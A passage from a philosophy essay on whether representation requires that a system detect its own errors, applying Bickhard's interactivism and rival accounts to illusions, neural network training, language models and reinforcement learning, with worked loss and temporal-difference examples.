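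This would deal with the illusion, but it would count too many states as representations. The post robot detects that its shuffle has failed. If that were enough, screwing a thermometer inside the robot would make the robot represent the room's temperature too, even if the reading never affected anything the robot did. Bickhard would also lose his original argument that a *state* represents nothing for a system if it could never be wrong for that system.

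He would do better with a version in between. Hacohen and Aizawa's wording requires a system to detect errors in tokenings of a representation, which needn't mean every tokening. People constantly judge by eye that one thing is longer than another, and they often discover they were wrong, as when a sofa won't fit through a door. The Müller-Lyer lines produce a judgement of the same kind, so it can be false and still count as a representation even if this particular error is never discovered.

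To use this reply, Bickhard has to say which occurrences are of the same kind. If lines with fins formed their own kind, hardly anyone without a ruler would detect an error of that kind. He can answer that two occurrences are of the same kind when they set up the same anticipations. The line that looks longer leads the viewer to expect what she would expect of any longer thing, for example that it would stick out if she put the two lines side by side. This answer seems good, and so the familiar illusion is not a counterexample to his condition. But the answer doesn't help with the hidden state about distance unless that state also sets up anticipations.

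### Colours that might not be there

The reply treats illusions as exceptions within a kind of judgement that is mostly reliable, or at least open to correction. By contrast, Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, describes *reliable misrepresentation*, in which a state is usually false, and false in the same way whenever the same circumstances recur. She compares it to an aptitude test that gives students much the same score each time but measures something other than aptitude, such as hours of preparation. An illusion is more like the distorted score a generally accurate test gives a student who takes it in a second language.

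Her main example is colour. Some philosophers think that objects don't have the colours people see, only surfaces that reflect light in various ways. If they are right, people misrepresent a tomato every time they see it as red. The error would still be useful. A driver whose car always looks red can find it in a car park by looking for red things, even if no car is red. Similarly, tasting foods as sweet or bitter could steer people towards sugars and away from many poisons even if no food had either quality.

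Mendelovici argues in this paper that a theory of representation shouldn't rule out such errors, not that they actually occur. She also argues that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan make them practically impossible. When colour experience helped our ancestors, it presumably occurred, as it does now, with certain ways of reflecting light. On a theory like Millikan's, it would therefore represent those ways of reflecting light and be true. Mendelovici thinks the problem is that all these theories tie misrepresentation to some further defect, such as unusual surroundings or a weak causal connection. Colour experience might be false without having any other defect.

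In *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, the philosopher Marc Artiga argues that theories like Millikan's can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation and that excluding the rest is not objectionable. In her reply, *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016), Mendelovici points out that Artiga accepts that these theories exclude the cases she calls clean, in which the false state is useful and otherwise works well. They disagree about whether a theory ought to allow for such cases.

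Her diagnosis fits Bickhard too, although he rejects the theories she criticises. For him, the further defect is a failed anticipation. The driver anticipates that looking for red will lead her to her car, and it does. If the driver's experience of red consists only of such anticipations, it is true, and an old dispute about colour is settled without any study of surfaces. Bickhard could instead say that people can discover the error, if there is one, by studying light and surfaces. But a monkey that picks ripe figs by their colour will never study either. The monkey's experience would then be correct and the physicist's false, even if the fig looked the same to both.

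That result is odd but not obviously wrong. Bickhard would deny that the monkey's experience attributes any property to the fig beyond what the monkey can do with it. Mendelovici's example can't show that he is mistaken, because the monkey would behave the same way whichever of them was right.

### A ruler on the lines

When the woman measures the lines, she detects an error without failing at any practical task. This fits well with Bielecka and Miłkowski's coherence-checking view in *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, on which a system detects an error by finding that its own sources of information are inconsistent. It doesn't have to step outside all its sources and compare them with the world, which the sceptics said nobody could do.

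They contrast such checks with plain negative feedback, which only reduces the difference between a reading and a set value. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads 17 because it is in a cold draught, the heating comes on even if the rest of the room is at 22. The thermostat adjusts the heating in response to any difference and never checks whether the reading is accurate. An engineer can therefore explain everything it does without mentioning what the reading represents.

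Suppose the engineer adds a second sensor beside the first and a program that takes a third reading whenever the two disagree. If one sensor reads 17 and the other 22, the program responds to evidence that a reading is inaccurate. The numbers conflict only when taken as readings of the same thing, like the bearings on the navigator's two compasses. This is a reason to say that checking several sources involves sensitivity to content, which plain feedback need not involve.

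Physically, the program may only be doing feedback again, with the disagreement as the quantity to reduce. But responding to the disagreement is useful only because a disagreement means that at least one reading is inaccurate. An explanation of why the check works therefore has to mention accuracy, unlike an explanation of how the thermostat turns on the heating.

The ruler works in a similar way. The woman's first source is how the lines look, and the second line looks longer. She lays the ruler along the first line, with zero at the left end, and finds the right end at eight centimetres. If the second line is longer, its right end should lie beyond the eight. She moves the ruler down and finds the end exactly at the eight. Her two sources can't both be right about the lines, so she has detected an error. Detecting it also changes what she does. If she is copying the lines in wood, she will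 cut two equal pieces.

The conflict doesn't by itself show which source is wrong, and she read the ruler with the same eyes that misled her about the lines. But to read it she only had to see whether the end of a line met a mark, without comparing lengths across the page, so the fins were less likely to interfere. She can also cover the fins, or fold the paper so that one line lies on top of the other. These checks are valuable because they don't share the weakness of her first comparison. If she had asked a friend which line looked longer, he would probably have agreed with her, which would have hidden the error.

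Bickhard could describe this as a failed anticipation, because the look of the lines led her to expect the ruler to read more than eight. He would still disagree with the coherence-checking view about content, which that view takes to depend on a mechanism's biological function rather than on what the system anticipates. On that view, a separate mechanism can detect errors, so a visual system that never corrects itself can still have false contents that make a difference, provided it belongs to someone who can measure the lines.

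### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, treats error detection as one of several conditions for representation. He begins with a challenge from the philosopher William Ramsey. Anyone who calls part of a mechanism a representation should be able to show that it does a representation's job, just as a biologist can show that the heart does the job of a pump. Ramsey argues that simple detectors fail this challenge because reliably responding to a feature and passing on its causal influence isn't the same as representing it.

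Gładziejewski proposes four conditions for a mechanism that really does represent. A map in the hands of a walker illustrates them:

1. *Structural resemblance*. The relations among the parts of the representation mirror relations in the thing it represents, as distances on the map mirror distances on the ground.
2. *Action guidance*. The system uses the representation to guide what it does, as the walker uses the map to choose a path.
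3. *Decouplability*. The system can use the representation when it is not in contact with the thing represented. The walker can plan her route at home the night before.
4. *Error detection*. The system can find out that the representation is inaccurate, as the walker does when she reaches a river and there is no bridge where the map shows one.

He wants to combine correspondence theories of representation with theories, such as Bickhard's, that explain representation by how it guides action. He holds that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, because anything that meets them all is similar enough to clear examples of representation, but that they are not individually necessary, so he doesn't offer them as a definition. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (2023) takes the same position on accounts based on structural resemblance, and allows for other ways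 of representing.

Illusions don't threaten a view like Gładziejewski's, because a state in the visual system that met the first three conditions but failed the fourth, error detection, might still be a representation, though a less typical one. Bickhard can't simply adopt this answer, because his conclusion about machines depends on error detection being necessary. On Gładziejewski's view, a network that can't detect its own errors lacks one mark of a typical representational mechanism, but it doesn't follow that the network represents nothing.

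### What error detection might be necessary for

*I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019), which summarises a Polish book on misrepresentation, treats a system's ability to detect its own representational errors as a sign that it has access to the contents of its representations.

This suggests a weaker condition than Bickhard's. Perhaps a state can be false even if the system can never find out, but a system has access to its own correctness only if it can detect some of its errors. On this view, the visual system misrepresents the Müller-Lyer lines and has no access to the mistake, while the woman with the ruler has access to it. Bickhard's point about learning supports this weaker condition well, and externalists can accept the condition while rejecting his stronger one.

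The two conditions have different consequences for AI. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a language model that varies with the locations of cities, and the model can't detect errors involving this pattern. If representation requires error detection, the researchers have found only a correspondence that is informative to them. If only access requires error detection, the pattern might represent locations for the model, and sometimes misrepresent them.

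Philosophers and AI researchers would then have to establish what such states represent. Iwan Williams (2026), in *Can structural correspondences ground real-world representational content in large language models?*, argues that models trained only on text might represent the world beyond it, partly because relations among their inner states match relations among things in the world. He considers this a live empirical possibility, but says that researchers would first have to rule out less ambitious interpretations, such as that the states represent only patterns in the text. Researchers would also need to explain how the states could be false. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue, criticizes most work in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, for not handling this difficulty.

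It is easier to test whether a model can tell if its own answers are correct. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) note that if a system's confidence comes from the same signal that produced its answer, it will always be most confident in the answer it gave, so it can't detect that the answer is wrong. To detect the error, it needs a partly independent signal that can conflict with the first, just as the woman needed something other than how the lines looked.

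Two networks might check X-rays for fractures, one by giving a verdict on a single image and the other by comparing its verdicts on two images taken from different angles and flagging any disagreement. Both label a shadow on a healthy wrist a fracture, but the second finds no fracture from the other angle and flags the case. If Bickhard's stronger condition is right, the first network has misrepresented nothing, and only the radiologist who relied on it has made a mistake. If the weaker condition is right, both networks have misrepresented the wrist, but only the second has any way to detect its mistake. Whichever condition is right, the engineers, not the network, decided that the two verdicts should agree.

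## A network trained by backpropagation: whether the loss is the network's own error

The X-ray network that judges one image at a time never detects a mistake when a hospital uses it. But it learned to recognise fractures by making many mistakes in training, each of which changed its weights. If the loss that measured those mistakes is the network's own error, even a very simple classifier meets Bickhard's condition while it is learning.

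### One training step

Suppose a network sorts photographs into flies, pebbles and shadows. It computes three scores for each photograph, one per category. A standard formula turns these into probabilities by raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Scores of 0.69, 1.95 and 0 become roughly 2, 7 and 1, which add up to 10, so the network gives "fly" a probability of 0.2, "pebble" 0.7 and "shadow" 0.1.

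The training program then looks up the label somebody gave the photograph. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that label. It is zero if the probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the label is "fly", the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the label is "pebble", the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36.

Next, the program computes the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each score rose slightly. For this kind of loss, the program just subtracts 1 from the probability of the labelled class and leaves the other two probabilities as they are.

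| | Fly | Pebble | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient if the label is "fly" | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gradient if the label is "pebble" | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

The −0.8 means raising the "fly" score by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.008. But the program can change the scores only by changing the weights, so it needs a gradient for every weight. It computes these gradients by *backpropagation*, working back from the scores one layer of units at a time.

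Suppose a weight connects a unit with an activity of 0.5 to the "fly" score. If the label is "fly", the gradient for this weight is −0.8 × 0.5, or −0.4. The program changes each weight by a small fraction of its gradient, in the opposite direction. If that fraction is one hundredth, this weight rises by 0.004. If the label is "pebble", the gradient is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and the same weight falls by 0.001.

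The photograph, the weights and the three probabilities are the same in both cases. Only the label differs, and it determines the size of the loss and the direction the weights move. If an annotator mislabels a fly as "pebble", the loss is only 0.36, and training makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

This alone does not show that the error exists only for the annotator, since any state that can be false depends on something outside it. The post robot was in state A whether there were tiles or plastic in front of it, and only the floor determined whether its anticipation was true. The difference is that the robot's own counter then stopped at eleven, and the robot changed its gait. The classifier's processing ends when it has produced its three probabilities, and the label goes to the training program.

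### Bickhard's argument from learning

For Bickhard, learning to represent is a form of guidance by error, so it requires errors that the learner can detect. If a system improves reliably without being able to tell whether its last attempt failed, something else must be guiding it, and he calls such learning "pre-formed or pre-designed". He makes the claim only for "the general case", which leaves room for an occasional lucky change. Bickhard and Campbell discuss learning at greater length in *Topologies of Learning and Development* (1996), where they trace the faults of the usual accounts to a shared mistake about representation.

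Trained networks are awkward for this claim because they plainly improve. Before training, the fly classifier does no better than chance. Afterwards it may be right about nearly every photograph. If the network has learned to represent flies and Bickhard's claim is true, there are three possibilities:

1. The network detects its own errors.
2. The designers put the result there in advance.
3. The learner is a larger system that includes the training procedure.

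Bickhard could decline to choose. He holds that a trained network only sorts its inputs, so he can say that it never learned to represent anything and needed no detectable error to reach its current state. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that the network doesn't represent, so he can't also use the network's learning to show that it doesn't.

### Does the network detect the loss?

There is some reason to count the loss as the network's own error. The gradient depends on the network's own weights and activities, and it changes the network without anyone watching. After a "fly" label, the weights differ from what they would have been after a "pebble" label, so the mismatch between output and label makes a difference inside the system.

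But something inside a system can change without the system detecting an error. A surgeon could compare a sleeping student's exam paper with the answer key, then adjust the student's brain so that she does better. The next day she would give better answers without ever having found out that the old ones were wrong. The network is in much the same position. It takes in photographs but never the loss, so it can't respond to a large loss by, for example, processing the photograph again.

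The classifier also anticipates very little. In Bickhard's A/B machine, an indication pointed to a state that the machine would enter if things went well. The classifier never receives a label, so it has no state that it would enter when the right label arrived. The training program can treat the 0.7 as an expectation that the label will be "pebble", because it has both the probability and the label.

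A defender of the network might object that animals learn in the same way, because a young bird learning to peck at beetles knows nothing about the link that the food strengthens in its brain. That is true, but the bird tastes the food, and the strengthening happens in the same animal. For the network to match the bird, the loss calculation and backpropagation would have to count as parts of the learner, which would then be a larger system than the network.

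### Did the designers put the result there?

Engineers design the standard before training starts, in the sense that they choose the classes and the formula for the loss, collect the photographs and pay people to label them. But nobody designs what the network learns. Engineers don't choose the weights, and they usually can't tell from them how the network recognises a fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that learns to sort faces by sex and may then do well with faces outside its training set, for which nobody supplied the answers.

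"Pre-formed" is also a poor description of what the network learns. The number of units and the way they connect limit what a network can compute, so every possible result of training exists beforehand as a possible setting of the weights. But brain cells also limit what a person can think, and if limits of this kind made learning pre-formed, nobody would have learned anything.

Bickhard's own view of learning also makes the label hard to apply. In a passage quoted in Downes's *Naming Does Not Necessitate Existence* (2007), Bickhard says that the world can't impress a competent system for interaction on a passive mind the way a seal leaves its shape in wax, and that such a system "must be constructed". Training is not much like pressing a seal into wax, because the word "fly" contains no information about what any weight should be. The program has to make a long series of small changes, each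 of which depends on how the last version of the network did. But if anything here does the constructing, it is the program, not the network.

### The network and its training program together

A system made up of the network, the labels and the training program does better on the four questions than the network alone. It produces an answer, compares it with a label, and changes its later answers according to the mismatch. On the functional reading, the standard is also the system's own, because the system applies it through its own processing. Treating this larger system as the learner is the most plausible way to reconcile Bickhard's claim with the fact that something has learned.

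It is less clear what the larger system has detected. A loss of 1.61 shows that the network and the label disagree, like the navigator's two compasses, but not which of them is wrong. Ordinary training changes only the network, so the system detects only departures from the labels. A more elaborate program could also look for wrong labels. If most flies in the collection are labelled correctly, a fly labelled "pebble" may keep producing a high loss after the others' losses have fallen, and the program could flag it for someone to check. That program would have some ability to detect errors about flies.

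If the system includes the annotators, wrong labels become detectable, because a person can look at the photograph again. But then the system contains people who could recognise flies before there was any network, and the standard could simply be theirs. Any program that relies on an outside check has this problem of where to draw the system's boundary, but the network by itself doesn't detect the loss wherever the boundary is drawn.

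The larger system fares worse on the self-maintenance reading, because its existence doesn't depend on identifying flies correctly. The loss could rise with every training step and the computer would run just as well, at least until an engineer noticed and stopped it.

### When the target is the text that followed

Language models do most of their learning without annotators. They are trained to predict the next fragment of a text that somebody has already written. For simplicity, this example treats each fragment as a whole word. If a text begins "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. If the writer wrote "Canberra", the loss is 0.51. If the writer mistakenly wrote "Sydney", the loss is 1.20, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. What counts as an error therefore depends on what the writer wrote, even when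 it is false.

Even so, the next word resembles the outcome of an action more than a label does, because nobody chose it as the right answer to a question. It also becomes part of the input for the following prediction, so the model takes in the outcome, which the fly classifier never does. In principle, the model could compare the word it predicted with the word that came, within its own processing. Researchers would have to show that this happens, because a model could use the new word to predict the next one without detecting that it was unexpected.

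However, the model's prediction doesn't affect the text that follows. Even if it gave "Sydney" nearly all the probability, the text would still continue with "Canberra". The robot's shuffle helped produce the result it then registered, whereas a model in this kind of training is more like a spectator guessing the next card. Bickhard says that a purely passive system can't represent anything, but a spectator can be wrong about a card. Bickhard could reply that the spectator understands cards only because she has handled things all her life. That is plausible for people, but it doesn't show that nothing could learn by watching.

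In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call next-word prediction the model's *proximate function* and agree that its standard of success lies within language. They think a model may also acquire *ultimate functions*, such as describing real events accurately, which it performs by predicting words but whose standards of success depend on the world.

### When training stops

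Once the fly classifier is in use, its weights are fixed. Nobody computes a loss, because users' photographs have no labels. If a user complains about a mistake, the engineers may add the photograph to the next training set with the right label, but the weights then change because people recognised the error.

Even if the network and its training program together detected errors during training, the network that remains in use afterward doesn't. Bickhard requires only that a system detect errors occasionally, but the system must be able to do so now, so having detected them during training isn't enough. If past training gave the network's present states their content, that content would depend on history, and Bickhard rejects the view that content depends on history.

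One complication is that a language model with fixed weights can pick up a task from examples in a user's text, which is called *in-context learning*. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers gave models colour words paired with the three numbers computers use for each colour. They then asked for the numbers for other colour words, and GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, did well.

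The same paper cites research in which networks trained on sequences developed a procedure like gradient descent and applied it to the examples in their input, without changing their weights. If chatbots do this too, something like a loss may arise inside the network's processing after training has ended. That would be a much better candidate for an error the network detects than the loss in the training program. But it would still measure only a departure from the user's examples, and its effects would disappear with the conversation. Evidence from networks trained on sequence tasks also doesn't establish that large language models ordinarily work this way.

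### Functions that training might confer

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from historical theories of content like Millikan's and don't ask whether a network can detect its errors. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a model's inner state to be about something in the world. The state must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information.

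They argue that models trained on text can meet the condition about causes and information through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it, and a language model adds one more link to that chain of information.

Training provides the history of selection. After a model has learned to predict text, engineers usually train it further on people's rankings of its answers, based partly on truthfulness. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that inner states that help a model give true answers persist through this training because they carry information that matters to success. If such a state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed at its function, as a stopped heart has. The model has misrepresented the world, whether or not anything in it detects the failure.

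Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about models that have only learned to predict text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. Researchers found patterns of activity in the network that matched which player held each square. When they altered a pattern as if a piece had changed sides, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these patterns have the function of tracking the board, because they developed by helping the network predict moves. They expect such results only in limited areas for models that learn from ordinary writing, which lacks the strict rules of a game.

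This view reverses some of Bickhard's judgements about bodies. SayCan combines a language model with a robot but leaves the model's weights fixed. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about, because guiding a robot played no part in selecting those states. On the functional reading of Bickhard's condition, the model wouldn't need to have learned anything from the robot, as long as the whole system anticipated results and responded to failures.

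On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the fly classifier's states could be false even after release, when no loss exists. It is harder to say what the states are about. If every fly in the training photographs sat on a green leaf, training would have equally favoured a state that responds to flies and one that responds to dark things on leaves. The frog's response to black spots raises the same problem. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of AI systems may not match human concepts at all. That seems reasonable as a claim about content, but it means we can't rely on the annotator's word "fly" to settle when the network is wrong.

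### Can a training history make an error the network's own?

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that what matters is *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved for language models.

Bickhard's objection to Millikan also applies here. A network can't inspect its training history, just as a frog can't inspect its ancestry. Bickhard adds that history can affect the present only through current processes. His lion without ancestors has a counterpart in a network whose weights came from a random number generator and happen to match a trained network's exactly. The two networks would produce the same outputs, but on the historical account only the trained one could misrepresent anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models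 could be just as successful without referential grounding. If grounding requires a history of selection, the random network suggests that they could.

This is a strong objection to any claim that training history helps a released network detect its errors. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the network makes errors, because the history is a fact about the network whether or not anyone studies it, and it explains why the network has these weights and not others. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account explains how a network can have false states, but not how it could tell that they are false. They say they don't claim that models know what they mean or have any conception of truth or falsity.

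The standard applied in training may also be people's rather than the network's own. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune PID controllers, common devices that correct a quantity such as temperature according to how large an error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Such a controller has its inner states because they guide successful behaviour, but people judge that success, as they do for a trained network. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the controller as a trivial case, much as Bickhard accepted very simple machines, but people would still be judging its success.

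Dairy cows have very large udders because farmers bred from the cows that gave the most milk. On a historical account, producing that much milk is one of the udder's functions, and this is a fact about the cow. But an udder that produced only enough for a calf would be a failure for the farmer, not for the cow. Training a network is closer to breeding than to natural evolution, because people choose what counts as success. Training could therefore give the network's states functions, and perhaps content, without giving the network norms of its own.

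The human origin of the labels doesn't by itself settle whether the loss is the network's own error. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state came to have its meaning from whether it now has that meaning without an interpreter. The same distinction applies to standards. A child learns from her parents which animals to call horses, and the standard still becomes hers. She comes to apply it herself and takes back the word "horse" when the animal brays, whereas the released classifier has no way to take back the label "pebble".

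## A reinforcement learner and a robot: comparing predicted with actual outcomes

The fly classifier could learn only from photographs that somebody had labelled, but other programs learn from what happens after they act. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a number called the *reward* after each one, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward. Engineers use this method to train programs that play games or control robots. Many of these programs also predict how much reward they will get, and learn by comparing the prediction with the result.

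### One step of temporal-difference learning

Suppose a program controls a character who gathers berries in a computer game. For each place in the game, the program keeps an estimate of the total reward it will collect from there on. Earlier rewards count for more. With a *discount* of 0.9, a point that arrives one step later counts as 0.9 of a point, and two steps later as 0.81.

The character is standing by a stream, which the program estimates at 5. The program moves the character into a wood, where it picks a berry worth 1 point. The estimate for the wood is 3. Counting the berry and what should follow it, the stream now seems to have been worth 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, instead of 5. The difference is the *temporal-difference error*:

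error = reward + discount × next estimate − present estimate

1 + 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −1.3

The program then corrects its estimate for the stream by a fraction of the error, called the *learning rate*. If the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls by 0.13 to 4.87. This can change what the program does. Given a later choice between the stream and a hill that it estimates at 4.9, it will choose the hill, whereas before the correction it would have chosen the stream.

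If the designer had made the berry worth 3 points, the same move would have produced an error of 3 + 2.7 − 5, or +0.7. The estimate would have risen to 5.07, and the program would still have chosen the stream. So the program itself makes the prediction and computes the error, but the designer decides how much a berry is worth.

The designer chooses the rewards, but she doesn't decide whether each estimate is right. How much the program will collect from the stream depends on the game and on how the program plays, and she may have no idea how much that will be. Similarly, a farmer can ask a forecaster about rain rather than wind, but the weather determines whether the forecast is correct.

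A temporal-difference error shows that a prediction was wrong, not that something went badly. The error was −1.3 even though the character gained a berry, because the program had predicted more. The +0.7 is also an error, because the estimate was too low. If the character falls into a pit and loses 10 points, and the program predicted exactly that, the error is zero. An anticipation can therefore succeed or fail whether or not the designer would be pleased with the result.

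### Checking one estimate against another

Only the reward in the calculation came from the game. The 3 was another of the program's estimates and could have been wrong. This looks like the sceptics' circle, in which a system can compare its codes only with other codes.

Suppose the estimates are 2.7 for the stream and 3 for the wood, but there are no berries in the wood or anywhere beyond it. When the character walks from the stream to the wood, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 = 0, because the two estimates are consistent with each other even though both are wrong. The character then walks on to an empty clearing, which the program correctly estimates at 0. The error is 0 + 0 − 3 = −3, and the estimate for the wood falls to 2.7. On the next walk from the stream to the wood, the error is 0.9 × 2.7 − 2.7 = −0.27, so the estimate for the stream also begins to fall.

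The program can therefore detect a mistake about the stream that it missed at first, because it compares some of its estimates directly with the rewards it does or doesn't receive. Detection may take many visits, but the program still does more than Bickhard requires, which is that a system detect its errors occasionally.

As with the classifier, if engineers turn off learning when they release the program, error detection ends. The program still chooses actions but no longer corrects its estimates.

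### Does the error represent a mistake?

Brains seem to compute something similar. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and other researchers recorded the activity of neurons that release dopamine in monkeys' brains. A light or a sound came about a second before a squirt of fruit juice. Once a monkey was used to this, the neurons fired more at the signal and didn't respond to the juice. If no juice came, their firing dropped when it was due. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons in these experiments behaved almost exactly as temporal-difference learning would predict.

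In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that such a signal represents something about another representation. A blog post of the same title (2014) illustrates this with a price tag. A shopper who remarks that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is talking about the tag but not its content, while one who remarks that the price is lower than last week's is talking about its content. Shea counts a signal as a *metarepresentation* if the conditions under which it is correct concern another representation's content.

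On his view, a reward prediction error has two kinds of content. In the berry game, the −1.3 would indicate that the program's estimate for the stream is 1.3 higher than the latest feedback supports. It would also be an instruction to lower the estimate in proportion.

Shea's argument assumes that the program's estimate of reward is a representation. Bickhard would want a reason to accept this. On the functional reading, his own test provides one, because the program anticipates an amount of reward and can register that it anticipated wrongly. Anyone who accepts this reason can also accept Shea's further conclusion that the program represents its own mistake. That conclusion doesn't show that the mistake matters to the program, because Shea's criterion would apply in the same way whatever the designer chose to reward.

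Carrie Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, rejects Shea's conclusion. She holds that prediction error signals are evaluations, which a system can use to adjust itself, and that evaluations differ from representations in purpose and in their kind of normativity. Bickhard doesn't have to take sides, because in his A/B machine a failure only has to affect what the machine does next, and no part of the machine has to represent the failure. He is closer to Figdor here, although he would call the anticipation that failed a representation.

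### What Rafiee and Sutton grant, and what they withhold

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, has recently considered how close reinforcement learning comes to having norms of its own. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) urge AI researchers to adopt ideas from enactivism and related traditions. They distinguish whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria of success come from the system itself.

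In their view, a classifier trained on labels does neither. A symbolic planning program can check whether it has met a goal, but somebody specified the goal, and the check usually gives only a yes or no. A control system such as a thermostat does better on the first question, because it measures from moment to moment how far it is from its target.

A reinforcement learner can also take an action's later results into account. Suppose the character in the berry game pushes through thorns, which costs 1 point, and reaches a clearing that the program estimates at 8, or 7.2 after a discount of 0.9. If the estimate for the place it left was 5, the error is −1 + 7.2 − 5, or +1.2. The program raises that estimate even though the immediate result was a loss. A thermostat that only measured its distance from a target couldn't take later results into account.

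Rafiee and Sutton say that reinforcement learning "captures an important aspect of normativity" because evaluation is part of the agent's continuing activity. But they don't credit it with the other aspect, because the reward function sets the criteria from outside the agent. They also warn that reinforcement learning's structural resemblance to enactivism does not make the two equivalent. Their view comes close to saying that a reinforcement learner passes Bickhard's condition on the functional reading but fails it on the self-maintenance reading.

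Some researchers have tried to make the criteria less external with *intrinsic motivation*, which generates rewards inside the program. For example, the berry program might get a point whenever its predictions improve. Nobody would then have to decide what a berry is worth, and the designer might not be able to guess how the program would spend its time, but she would still have decided that better predictions are worth having. Rafiee and Sutton regard such methods as steps towards autonomy, but say that norms arising from an agent's own organisation remain "unrealized".

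Animals don't choose their basic rewards either, so it may seem unfair to hold the designer's choice against the program. In slides on learning and value, de Font Reaulx gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese, so that the sound comes to predict something valuable. On one of the two views in the slides, an animal's rewards are innate signals from things such as food, sex and harm, so the mouse didn't decide to like cheese, just as the program didn't decide to value berries.

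This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a standard can't belong to a system if something else put it there. Bickhard can instead point out that a mouse that stopped finding food rewarding would soon starve, whereas the program runs equally well whether its character finds every berry or none. The slides also describe a view on which reward includes achieving goals that the individual has acquired, such as truth or fairness. If that is right, some animals can acquire new standards, but the berry program can't, because its reward function stays as the designer wrote it.

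### Programs built on interactivist lines

Some researchers have built systems that draw more on Bickhard's theory than on reinforcement learning. *Interactivism in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Intelligent Robotics* (Stojanov, Trajkovski and Kulakov, 2006) describes Petitagé, a simulated agent that learns about a maze by trying to move through it. In one experiment, the researchers left out its navigation system and gave it a fixed string of more than thirty moves. When something blocked a move, the agent skipped to the next possible move in the string.

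The agent started with the same string in two mazes but completed different sequences of moves. In a maze of corridors, it made an average of 19.6 moves from the string, with long runs of "forward". In a more open maze, it made an average of 26.9, with more turns.

However, it was Stojanov and colleagues, not the agent, who compared the sequences. They wrote a formula for how much two sequences differ, plotted the results on a flat map, and drew boundaries around the groups by hand. The map's *stress*, a measure of how much it distorts the measured differences, was 0.38, and statisticians usually call anything above 0.2 poor. Stojanov and colleagues offer the formula as one way to build a detector that would let the agent tell the mazes apart. In the experiment, the agent predicted nothing and so detected no error, like the A/B machine before anyone had linked A and B to strategies.

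Error detection is much clearer in Tam-Tam, a program by Buisson described in the same article. A person taps a rhythm on a single key, and the program predicts when the next tap will come. It runs several candidate rhythms at once and uses whichever has been predicting best. Suppose the taps come every half second, and then one comes after three-quarters of a second. A candidate that predicted another half second is off by a quarter of a second. The program can stretch or compress the intervals of a candidate that otherwise fits, or create new candidates by adding, removing or replacing notes.

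Stojanov and colleagues say that Tam-Tam uses "internally detectable representational error". On the functional reading they are right, because the program predicts when a tap will come, detects whether it was early or late, and adjusts its later predictions. It does this in about 400 lines of code. *Anticipative coordinated cognitive processes for interactivist and Piagetian theories* also presents a rhythm program that works by prediction and a similar method for reaching goals.

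As a listener, though, Tam-Tam is like the spectator guessing the next card, because its predictions don't affect the tapping. Stojanov and colleagues cite Parisi and Cecconi's finding that networks learned hidden properties of their surroundings better when they could partly control their own input. This supports Bickhard's emphasis on action, at least as a way of learning.

A different approach gives the agent preferences among interactions. *Interactional motivation in agents and robots*, part of the IDEAL online course on developmental learning, contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning. To make a reinforcement learner seek food, the designer rewards it for reaching certain states of the world, so she has to specify what counts as food. With *interactional motivation*, she gives a positive value to biting something and getting a good taste. The agent can then discover edible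 things she never thought of. This fits well with Bickhard's frog, which represents chances to eat rather than flies.

But the designer still chooses which interactions are good. The simplest program in the IDEAL Course has two actions, one with a result worth −1 and the other with a result worth 1. It starts with the first action and enters a state the programmer has labelled "pained". It then switches to the second, enters a state labelled "pleased", and repeats that action for ever. If the programmer swaps the two values, the program will repeat the first action for ever.

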